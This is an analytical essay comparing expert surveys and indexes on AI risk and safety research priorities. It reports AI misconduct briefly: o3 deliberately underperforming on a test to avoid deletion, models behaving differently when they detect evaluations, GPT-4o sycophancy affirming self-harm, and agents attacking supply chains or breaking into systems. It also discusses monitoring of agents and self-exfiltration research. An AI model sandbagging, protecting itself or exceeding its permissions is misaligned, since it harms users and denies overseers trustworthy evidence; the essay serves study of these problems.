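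Few of the experts came from the groups with the most responsibility. Of those who named their type of employer, 4% worked at frontier AI companies and about 5% in government. A panel with more people from these groups might have assigned responsibility differently.

There is normally a gap between those who cause a risk and those who suffer from it. Airline passengers, for example, cannot inspect the engines, so they rely on engineers and regulators. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation closes this gap with binding standards, enforcement and liability, which AI mostly lacks. A developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, and it has a reason to lobby for weaker rules. The researchers conclude that voluntary action will not be enough. Their ratings show that experts expect developers and governments to act, but their claim that companies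 will fall short without enforcement comes from the economics of shared risks, which the survey did not test.

### A different question, a different order

The order differed from the severity ranking when the whole panel chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, but got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if choices had been spread evenly. Power centralization came second with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern, while overreliance on AI ranked far higher for concern than for severity.

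Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind more easily, or that people care about things the severity scale leaves out. The scale does seem a poor fit for overreliance, since none of its ten areas covers emotional dependence, lost skills or weaker friendships, which are much of what people fear from it. The scale also measures the size of a harm but not whether it can be reversed, and one expert chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is hard to undo.

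When choosing three risks, experts could also consider factors that the severity question had excluded. One skipped likely harms such as privacy breaches because safeguards would probably reduce them soon, and chose risks that looked harder to prevent. Another chose the loss of human control over decisions because it would be neglected and because the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the next five years. These experts were considering tractability, neglectedness and urgency as well as severity, and a tally of their choices cannot separate these factors.

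## How experts rate what research could achieve

The Delphi experts had to imagine "pragmatic" precautions without knowing what they would cost. O'Brien and colleagues gave their specialists a budget and a deadline, so their survey is the most direct evidence on what research could achieve. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable different safeguards are.

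### The two statements

Specialists read a short description of each research area in their chosen categories, then rated their agreement with two statements on the five-point scale.

The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability statement was that an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would produce significant, measurable progress on the area's underlying challenges.

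The importance statement is about fully solving a problem, while the tractability statement is only about making progress on it. Someone could strongly agree with both statements about detecting deception because a full solution would prevent disasters and $10 million would pay for better tests. The same person could believe that $10 million would fall far short of a full solution. High ratings on both statements therefore do not mean that the money would make a disaster much less likely.

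The word "measurable" probably also raised the ratings of some areas. Building a test produces a measurement, but it may take years to show that a theory of how neural networks learn is correct.

The effect of additional money depends on how many people already work on a problem. Twenty more researchers could transform a field of ten but would make little difference in a field of thousands. This may be one reason defending against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) averaged only 3.25 for tractability. Its four raters may also simply have thought the problem was hard.

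### What $10 million can buy

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including computers and overheads, $10 million pays for 20 researchers for two years. A team of that size is large for writing tests but small for redesigning the hardware that AI models run on.

Suppose a new test of hacking ability costs $8 million, and a more secure chip costs $80 million but prevents a hundred times as much harm. A specialist who assumes a budget of $10 million would call the test tractable and the chip hopeless. A funder with $100 million could pay for both, and the chip would prevent ten times as much harm per dollar as the test. The assumed deadline has a similar effect on ratings of work that more money cannot speed up.

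O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that specialists considered highly important but, in the researchers' words, "not tractable" at this scale. Several concern a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can copy the model. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Area | What the work involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Limiting who and what can reach the weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
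| Supply chain integrity and secure development | Checking hardware and software components for tampering | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of reasoning | Working out how language models reason internally | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying its own weights elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Weight security and key management | Encrypting the weights and guarding the keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
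| Confidential computing and environment isolation | Running models inside sealed hardware | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Spotting sabotage of a model or its training data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Finding out what a model knows but does not reveal | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |

Six of the eight are security engineering. The other two, mechanistic understanding and eliciting latent knowledge, are attempts to understand models deeply.

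Only access control and self-exfiltration averaged below 3, the neutral point, so "not tractable" is too strong for most of these areas. Mechanistic understanding averaged 3.5, and O'Brien and colleagues also list it among their 15 most promising areas.

They recommend that funders with more than $10 million launch coordinated security programmes lasting two to five years. This is sensible, but the ratings do not show that it would work, because nobody asked the specialists about a larger sum. A low rating could mean that a problem is expensive to solve, that solving it takes a long time or that nobody knows how to solve it, and a bigger budget mainly helps with expense. Expense is a plausible obstacle for access control, since banks and armies already know a lot about restricting access to secrets. For eliciting latent knowledge, a lack of ideas may be the bigger obstacle.

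Gekker and colleagues did not fix a sum, so an expensive security project could still rank well if it mattered enough.

### The highest-ranked areas

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by promise score, the product of the two means. These five came out on top, again with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | What the work involves | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
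| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | Testing whether models could help someone make such weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | Testing whether models can deceive, plot or manipulate | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
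| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | Building automated tools that track what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | Testing models' skill at attacking and defending computer systems | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues say six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The six are probably the three kinds of test in the table, plus uncovering abilities that a model hides (sixth), measuring how groups of agents behave (seventh) and estimating the threat from AI-assisted hacking (ninth). Three areas of pure theory, about why neural networks learn as well as they do, came last.

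Specialists doubted tractability more often than importance. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, 40 averaged at least 4 for importance, but only 17 did for tractability.

All six areas on interactions between multiple agents ranked in the top 18. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of growing concern about such systems, but it may also reflect who answered. Respondents chose whole categories to rate, so the four to seven raters for each area were probably mostly the same people, and a few optimists could have raised the scores of the whole category. Likewise, the same three or four people probably rated all three kinds of test in the top five.

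The exact order means little with so few raters. Four people rated the tractability of forecasting new abilities, but only three rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If the fourth had rated its importance 3, the area's promise score would have fallen to 19.13, moving it from first place to joint fourth.

O'Brien and colleagues say their published list of 15 promising areas includes only those averaging at least 4 on both questions. But two of the listed areas, mechanistic understanding and safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86), average below 4 on tractability. The list also omits two areas that meet the rule: accommodating several value systems at once, and transparency and communication between agents.

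For quick results, O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding "scalable oversight tools", dangerous-capability tests and multi-agent work. Scalable oversight usually means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and the five areas in that category ranked between 32nd and 69th. The recommendation matches the ratings only if "scalable oversight tools" refers to tools for monitoring agents.

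### Where specialists agreed and disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by *variance*, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Their appendix lists the areas with the lowest and highest variance, including these:

| Area | Raters | Variance in importance | Variance in tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest agreement** | | | |
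| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 16 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Multi-agent security | 6 to 7 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7 to 8 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 to 15 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Strongest disagreement** | | | |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 2.63 | 2.97 |
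| Feature and circuit analysis | 6 to 7 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Datacenter security | 7 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 5 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

For some areas, the mean, variance and number of raters are enough to work out the individual answers. Only one set of 16 ratings fits the tractability figures for detecting hidden capabilities, in which twelve people agreed that the problem was tractable and four strongly agreed. Fifteen agreed or strongly agreed that it was important, and one was neutral. This is the best-supported result in the survey, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for the top ranking of an area that only three or four people rated.

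By the same calculation, raters were deeply split over verifiable architectures, which are AI systems built so that engineers can prove things about their behaviour. Five of the 12 raters strongly agreed that $10 million would bring progress, and three strongly disagreed. The mean rating of 3.33 is just above "neutral", which only two raters chose.

Specialists also disagreed about hardware security, which accounted for four of the ten areas with the highest variance in ratings. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, they agreed that checking whether the methods work is worthwhile but disagreed about feature and circuit analysis, one of the main methods.

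### Optimism about one's own field

All but one of the specialists gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues call a strong signal for funders. But each specialist had many chances to do so. The 53 specialists made 546 assessments, or about ten each. (The survey report gives an average of 5.2 in a sentence about respondents, but that is the average per research area.)

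If specialists agreed with both statements for only a third of the areas they rated, someone who rated ten areas would have a (2/3)^10, or about 2%, chance of agreeing with both for none of them. Among 53 people, about one would do so, which is what happened. The real share was probably higher than a third, because some people rated only three to seven areas and because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Still, the finding is compatible with specialists rejecting a large share of the areas they rated.

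Specialists may also have favoured their own subjects. The split over verifiable architectures could have arisen that way, if those who build them gave 5s and those who work on something else gave 1s. It could equally reflect a real dispute about whether anyone can prove that a modern AI system is safe.

Bias did not raise ratings in every category. Up to 12 specialists rated the six areas under "theoretical foundations and provable safety", and none of the six reached an average of 4 on either question. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that topics popular in machine learning may have scored well because so many respondents were academics in that field. They had hoped for more than 53 responses and describe the results as directional.

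### Progress since the survey

Specialists gave their answers between December 2024 and March 2025, so the two years their predictions covered are almost over. The predictions concerned what an extra $10 million would do, and nobody can test them strictly because we can't observe the same field without the money. We can still check whether the leading areas have made progress. New funding has arrived from several sources. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced its first 60 grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

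**Forecasting new abilities.** The top-ranked area has made the least progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers and users still often discover unexpected abilities after a system's release. It also reports that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Some people may have predicted that increase, but good forecasts should make such jumps less abrupt.

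**Testing for dangerous capabilities.** Testing has spread, as the specialists hoped. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government tests, and the Singapore Consensus says that capability evaluations are almost ubiquitous but vary greatly in rigour. Partly because of these tests, several developers now report that they can no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping with biological weapons.

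The tests are still better at finding danger than at ruling it out, because a model might behave worse than it did in testing. In April 2025, a month after the survey closed, OpenAI reportedly failed to detect in its evaluations that GPT-4o was so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

**Testing for deception.** A deception test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, but models increasingly recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a memo by O'Brien and others, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing score. The memo also reports British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only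 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

These figures make it harder to rely on what models write about whether they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treats that rate as a lower bound. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, after which the model misbehaved more often in some of the staged scenarios. A test the model recognised would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

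Recognising tests may still have only a small effect on models' behaviour in many cases. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, but that this had changed its behaviour only modestly so far. Specialists were right that researchers could make measurable progress here, since they can now quantify a problem that few had measured in early 2025. But the models also changed, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

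Detecting hidden capabilities, the best-supported area, faces the same difficulty. UK AISI ran an exercise in December 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. All 16 raters had expected $10 million to produce this sort of measurable work.

**Overseeing AI agents.** The Singapore Consensus finds automated monitoring in nearly all frontier systems, though clever attacks can still evade it. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' activity. According to IT Brief Australia, tens of millions of monitored runs produced no incident of the highest severity. Both results are OpenAI's own account of its agents. In September 2026, UK AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models, so monitors have more of this behavior to catch.

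The survey's description of this area covered only automated tools, and human supervision has not kept pace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. This may have been reasonable because they tended to give agents small, quick tasks, but it would be a poor habit for tasks that take an agent all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the way agents are currently built weakens people's ability to supervise them, and that training could reinforce the effect. It is a position paper, so its argument needs testing.

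UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) is based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. The researchers concluded that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judged that newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. The interviewees disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour provide meaningful evidence and whether watching an agent's actions is enough to prevent harm.

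The specialists' optimism about research on interactions between agents looks premature. The Singapore Consensus reports that researchers have made real progress on getting simpler AI systems to cooperate, but that nobody has yet extended those techniques to frontier models. Agents built on language models now work in teams and deal with other people's agents, but their developers do not currently train them to handle agents that compete with them or try to exploit them.

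## How outside panels judge developers' efforts

The specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' study estimated what extra research could achieve, but research reduces risk only if developers use it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine companies' current safety practices. In the fourth edition, published in July 2026, no company earned an overall grade above C+.

### From evidence to grades

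The Institute's staff first choose *indicators*, which are specific things about a company for reviewers to consider, such as whether it pays outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards. The July edition has 37 of them in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, harmful incidents, military use |
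| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written policies for managing severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | What companies publish, which pledges they have signed, their stance on safety laws |

Staff supplemented companies' own documents with benchmark results, news reports and answers to the company survey. They also gave reviewers summaries of Chinese, European and American rules. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because they rely on government standards instead, so counting only promises would unfairly lower their scores.

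Each of the seven reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise. They gave one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. For example, three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, but a reviewer could base the governance grade almost entirely on the fourth, the company's legal structure.

The Institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If four reviewers grade a company's governance B, B, C and F, its governance score is (3 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 2.0, a C.

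| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
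| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Each overall letter grade is the score rounded down to the nearest grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the table gives it a C, although the Institute's written results call it a C+. xAI is 0.05 short of a D-. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised xAI from F to C, its overall score would rise by 0.08 and it would no longer fail. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to rank them. The larger gaps are much more reliable. For example, Meta would need to gain about two steps on the letter scale in every domain, such as from D+ to C, to catch up with Google DeepMind.

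The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how far the reviewers agreed. The governance C in the example above could also come from four reviewers who all chose C. Mistral's score shows some disagreement. If every reviewer had given Mistral an F in the five domains where its grade is F, its overall score would have been at most 0.17, from its D- for information sharing. Its actual score is 0.33, so in at least one of those domains one reviewer gave it a passing grade and another gave it an F. Apart from such deductions, readers have only the anonymous remarks the Institute chose to quote.

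### Why existential safety came last

Averaged across the nine companies, the letter grades come to about 1.6 for information sharing and 0.4 for existential safety. The best grade for existential safety is a D+, and six companies failed. (The Institute's summary puts the ceiling at C-, but no company in the table reached it.)

Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three scored above the rest because they have published more safety research and supported outside researchers more, so their grades mostly reflect research activity. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

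Some of the criticism concerned the research itself. One reviewer argued that interpretability is a poor main strategy because finding a problem inside a model does not prevent it. Another objection was that alignment is not enough either, because the models in some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, were arguably too willing to please their users. Researchers disagree on these questions, and O'Brien and colleagues' specialists were split over one of the main interpretability methods.

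A different panel might therefore have given different grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers who thought a loss of control unlikely would probably have been more lenient here. But the bottom five companies would almost certainly still have received poor grades, because they also did badly in domains that have little to do with loss of control.

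### What a grade measures

Few of the 37 indicators show whether a company's measures reduce harm. About five cover how its models behave or major harm involving them. These are four sets of benchmark tests and the record of major incidents. Most of the rest cover whether the company has a practice, has documented it, or has told anyone about it.

The Institute's grade descriptions combine the quality of a company's safety work with the level of harm. For risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art tests and "no serious harm potential", while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled harm. A company with excellent tests and a dangerous model fits neither description, so each reviewer had to decide which factor mattered more.

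A well-documented safety framework can score well even as its commitments weaken. Anthropic's framework received a B-, the highest grade in that domain. In 2023, the company committed to pausing development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in 2026, dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that strict measures by one company could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. One reviewer thought this change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the panel also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening similar pledges. But Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed, with defined thresholds and provisions for outside review.

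SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, separately rates the same kind of company frameworks. The Institute adopted SaferAI's four indicators, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. It also drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did all the scoring and could weigh the indicators as they liked. If a company's SaferAI rating differs from its Index grade, the difference therefore probably comes more from the judges than from the evidence.

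Benchmarks come closer to measuring results, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford University, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.97) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.96). On a set of hazardous virology questions that models should refuse to answer, Qwen scored 99.5 and Claude 42.3 (lower is better).

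Some scores are also missing or doubtful. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on a HELM test of social bias that accepts only exact matches, probably because its answers were in the wrong format. Gemini's published average leaves that test out. None of the four benchmark sets had results for Meta's Muse Spark, so reviewers judged Meta's current harms mainly on its record, including a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

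Reviewers also used their discretion unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all reversed bans on military use since 2024, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. According to the Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, where they cited a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he does not know how the military used the company's model. If reviewers had treated all the companies alike, Anthropic's B- for current harms might have been higher, or its rivals' grades lower.

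### How silence affects a grade

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous one. The four companies that did not answer are in the last four places.

Answering the survey counts directly in a company's favour, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, it would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score, or 0.07 points at most. The indirect effect can be larger, because staff scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items and gave 0 wherever they had no information. Google does not publish its policy but described it in the survey, and it averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7), which publishes its policy. Mistral states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel,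 but it gives few details and averaged 0.5. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and it got 0.

Companies can also avoid criticism by disclosing less. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff were already using its model before outside experts had finished testing it. Reviewers criticised this, and the Institute made it the subject of one of its main recommendations to OpenAI. The Institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order of these events, although Meta answered that its outside tests came first. Companies that never mentioned the timing avoided the criticism. Similarly, some reviewers noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but employees with no safe way to complain might not report it.

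Not answering probably hurts a company more than it helps, especially in governance. It cannot explain most of the ranking, because the companies that did not answer also publish less, and some do badly on benchmarks. Z.ai did answer, and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

Even when companies reply, the survey cannot cover safeguards that work only if they stay secret, because the Institute publishes every answer and tells companies not to include confidential information. The published record also contains some mistakes. The method section mentions 35 questions, but the questionnaire's sections add up to 34. One answer in OpenAI's column is about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers' grading sheets give a different answer for OpenAI, so this mistake may not have affected OpenAI's grade.

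### How companies replied

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt the models and can build in the controls they need. It also argued that openly available models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everybody.

This complaint has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is much harder once they have a copy. But the Institute also recorded that open release gives outside researchers deep access to Mistral's models. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release open models, scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Open release also does not stop a company from publishing a safety framework, which Mistral signed a pledge to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul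 but had not done by the time of the grading.

Other companies responded to the previous edition, from December 2025, in more general terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", while xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". According to The American Bazaar, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. None of these statements disputed a particular grade.

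Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took their growing participation as a sign that they care. They may care about safety or about their grades, and either motive could lead to better practices. But a company can also raise its grade by describing its existing practices more fully.

### A judgment from national security

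People who work in national security have also judged whether existing measures are adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put 70 questions to 111 current and former officials, retired generals and other specialists, and announced the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The respondents worked outside AI development but were familiar with the subject. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), published in the think tank's newsletter, quotes its chief executive as saying that 93% had worked on AI policy.

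Respondents were not confident that current or proposed measures for constraining AI would match the risk. The announcement gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether nearly everyone was doubtful or only a modest majority. One respondent complained of having "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use".

The most prominent number, 61%, is the share of respondents who put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. It includes someone who thinks the chance is 2% and would accept 1%, but not someone who thinks it is 10% and would accept 20%. The figure therefore depends on both respondents' forecasts and their tolerance for risk, and it does not measure how well anyone's safeguards work.

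The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, ten times the Delphi study's threshold. Some 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050. If the 61% had the same kind of event in mind, at least a fifth of all respondents thought the chance was below 5% and still considered it too high, or right at their limit. Respondents also answered these questions:

| Subject | Result |
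|---|---|
| Greatest threats to US national security | 72% put hostile misuse of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, in their top three |
| Artificial general intelligence, broadly AI as capable as people across most tasks | Median best guess 2032 |
| AI operating beyond human control, with no way to regain it | 33% expected this within ten years |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% said humans should make them |
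| Mandatory regulation of cybersecurity risks from AI | 93% of 42 cybersecurity specialists in favour |

The clearest sign that respondents would not leave the problem to voluntary measures is that 93% wanted regulation, although that figure covers only cybersecurity. Other answers point to gaps in government rather than in companies. More than a third of respondents called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", a rating that no one gave to any other risk.

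Respondents also doubted that officials could judge companies' safeguards for themselves. Several said policymakers lacked technical expertise, and one said they depended on industry voices, with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Respondents' low confidence in existing measures may be justified, but it probably comes from a general view of the situation, whereas the Index's reviewers tried to examine particular safeguards.

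The Future of Life Institute both ran the Index and supported the national security survey, so the two results are not fully independent evidence that safeguards are inadequate. The Forecasting Research Institute, a partner in the survey that specialises in collecting predictions, may have improved the survey's questions.

The think tank's own accounts of one result also differ. The Institute for Security and Technology announced that 70% of specialists in chemical, biological and similar weapons expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons within three years. Mauro quotes an adviser who said that 70% thought AI was already doing so and another 33% expected it within two or three years. Those shares add up to 103%, so the announcement is probably correct. Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so each accounts for about four percentage points.

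The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. It opened soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and closed just before an autonomous agent from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, is sure that such incidents would have influenced the answers.

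## What developers report about their own priorities and safeguards

Outside graders can read a company's safety policy, but they rarely see a product team decide which risks to address now and which to leave. Lee and colleagues asked 35 IBM developers about those decisions, all of whom had worked on reducing risks in an AI agent. Twenty of the agents were for customer support, information technology or corporate services.

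### A questionnaire, a ranking and a diagram

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. It listed eight principles, such as fairness, accountability, and privacy and security, and developers picked the three that concerned them most for their own product. They then rated how relevant the risks under each of the three were. Lee and colleagues took these risks from the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue.

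In an interview of about an hour, each developer described recent discussions in their team and then ranked five risks by how important they were to address. The researchers picked the five at random from the risks that developer had called relevant, so almost everyone ranked a different set.

Finally, each developer filled in a *bow-tie diagram* for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards that prevent the risk go on the left, and those that limit the damage go on the right. For example, the risk might be that an agent passes a customer's ID number to an outside service. One cause is that the agent can use both the customer database and a web search, so a rule against combining the two would go on the left. One consequence is fraud, so a system for warning customers quickly would go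 on the right.

### What the developers worried about

These are the concerns that came up in the interviews:

| Concern | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data an agent uses | 10 |
| An agent breaking the rules its developers set | 8 |
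| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what an agent does | 8 |
| Errors that build up across an agent's components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Attackers gaining access to the agent | 3 |

The order is different in the ranking exercise. The questionnaire did not list inaccuracy as such, and the closest risk was an agent making mistakes when it calls a tool. Of the first 20 developers in the study's list of participants, nine had this risk among the five they were given to rank, and only one put it first. Eight had a leak of confidential information among theirs, and seven of those put it first. Developers may run into inaccuracy most often but want most to avoid leaks.

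Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put threats to the product before wider harm to society, such as lost jobs or users' loss of privacy. The rankings make the conclusion about privacy less clear, because the leaks that developers feared included customers' personal data. But their reasons were partly commercial, as one developer ranked such a leak highly because clients always worried about it.

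Most of the evidence on jobs comes from the questionnaire. Developers could rank an agent's effect on jobs only if they had picked "human, social and environmental wellbeing" as one of their three principles, and only two of the first 20 had. One, who worked on customer support, ranked jobs fourth and the environment fifth. The other, who worked in healthcare, gave top rank to the effect on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

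### Why a risk moved up or down the list

When they explained their rankings, developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), whether people would use the product (13), how bad a failure would be after release (12), the law (11), and their clients or business goals (9). The law can turn harm to outsiders into a problem for the product. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, would not treat invented answers as "just a silly mistake" because financial rules applied to them.

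Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody knew how to fix it. One prioritized leaks of company data partly because the remedy was "not fully understood yet". Others ranked a risk lower when the fix looked easy. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' promise score is lower for problems that are hard to make progress on.

The developers ranked the risks that still threatened their product, so they would tend to rank a risk low if they expected to fix it soon. A funder, by contrast, wants to know where the next $10 million would achieve the most. A developer's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which risks are tractable, though a funder can use it to find risks for which nobody has a working remedy. This pattern rests on a few interviews, since only nine of the 35 interviewees talked about how hard a remedy would be.

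Under the developers' approach, easy fixes may stay at the bottom of the list and never get done. A high ranking did not guarantee action either. Twenty-two developers said safeguards added to engineering costs, 12 that they made the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with business priorities, and nine that there was too little time. Fifteen described risks they saw as partly someone else's job. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority.

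### The safeguards they used

The most common safeguard, which 15 developers used, was to make the agent less adaptable. One team had switched from an agent that chose its own steps to a fixed workflow. Fourteen checked the agent's work, often with another AI model, and 14 used ordinary software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review. Thirteen showed users where an answer came from or what the agent had done, 11 filtered the data going in and out, and seven required a person to approve certain actions.

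Many of these safeguards work by removing what makes an agent useful. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one developer told the researchers. A team that reports strong safeguards may therefore have a less useful product, and commercial pressure could later lead it to undo those safeguards.

Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, because many also ran on AI models and could fail in the same unpredictable ways as the agent. Ten had trouble assessing the risks. One who built an agent for legal work saw "almost no way" to tell whether an answer was correct. Another relied on a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution".

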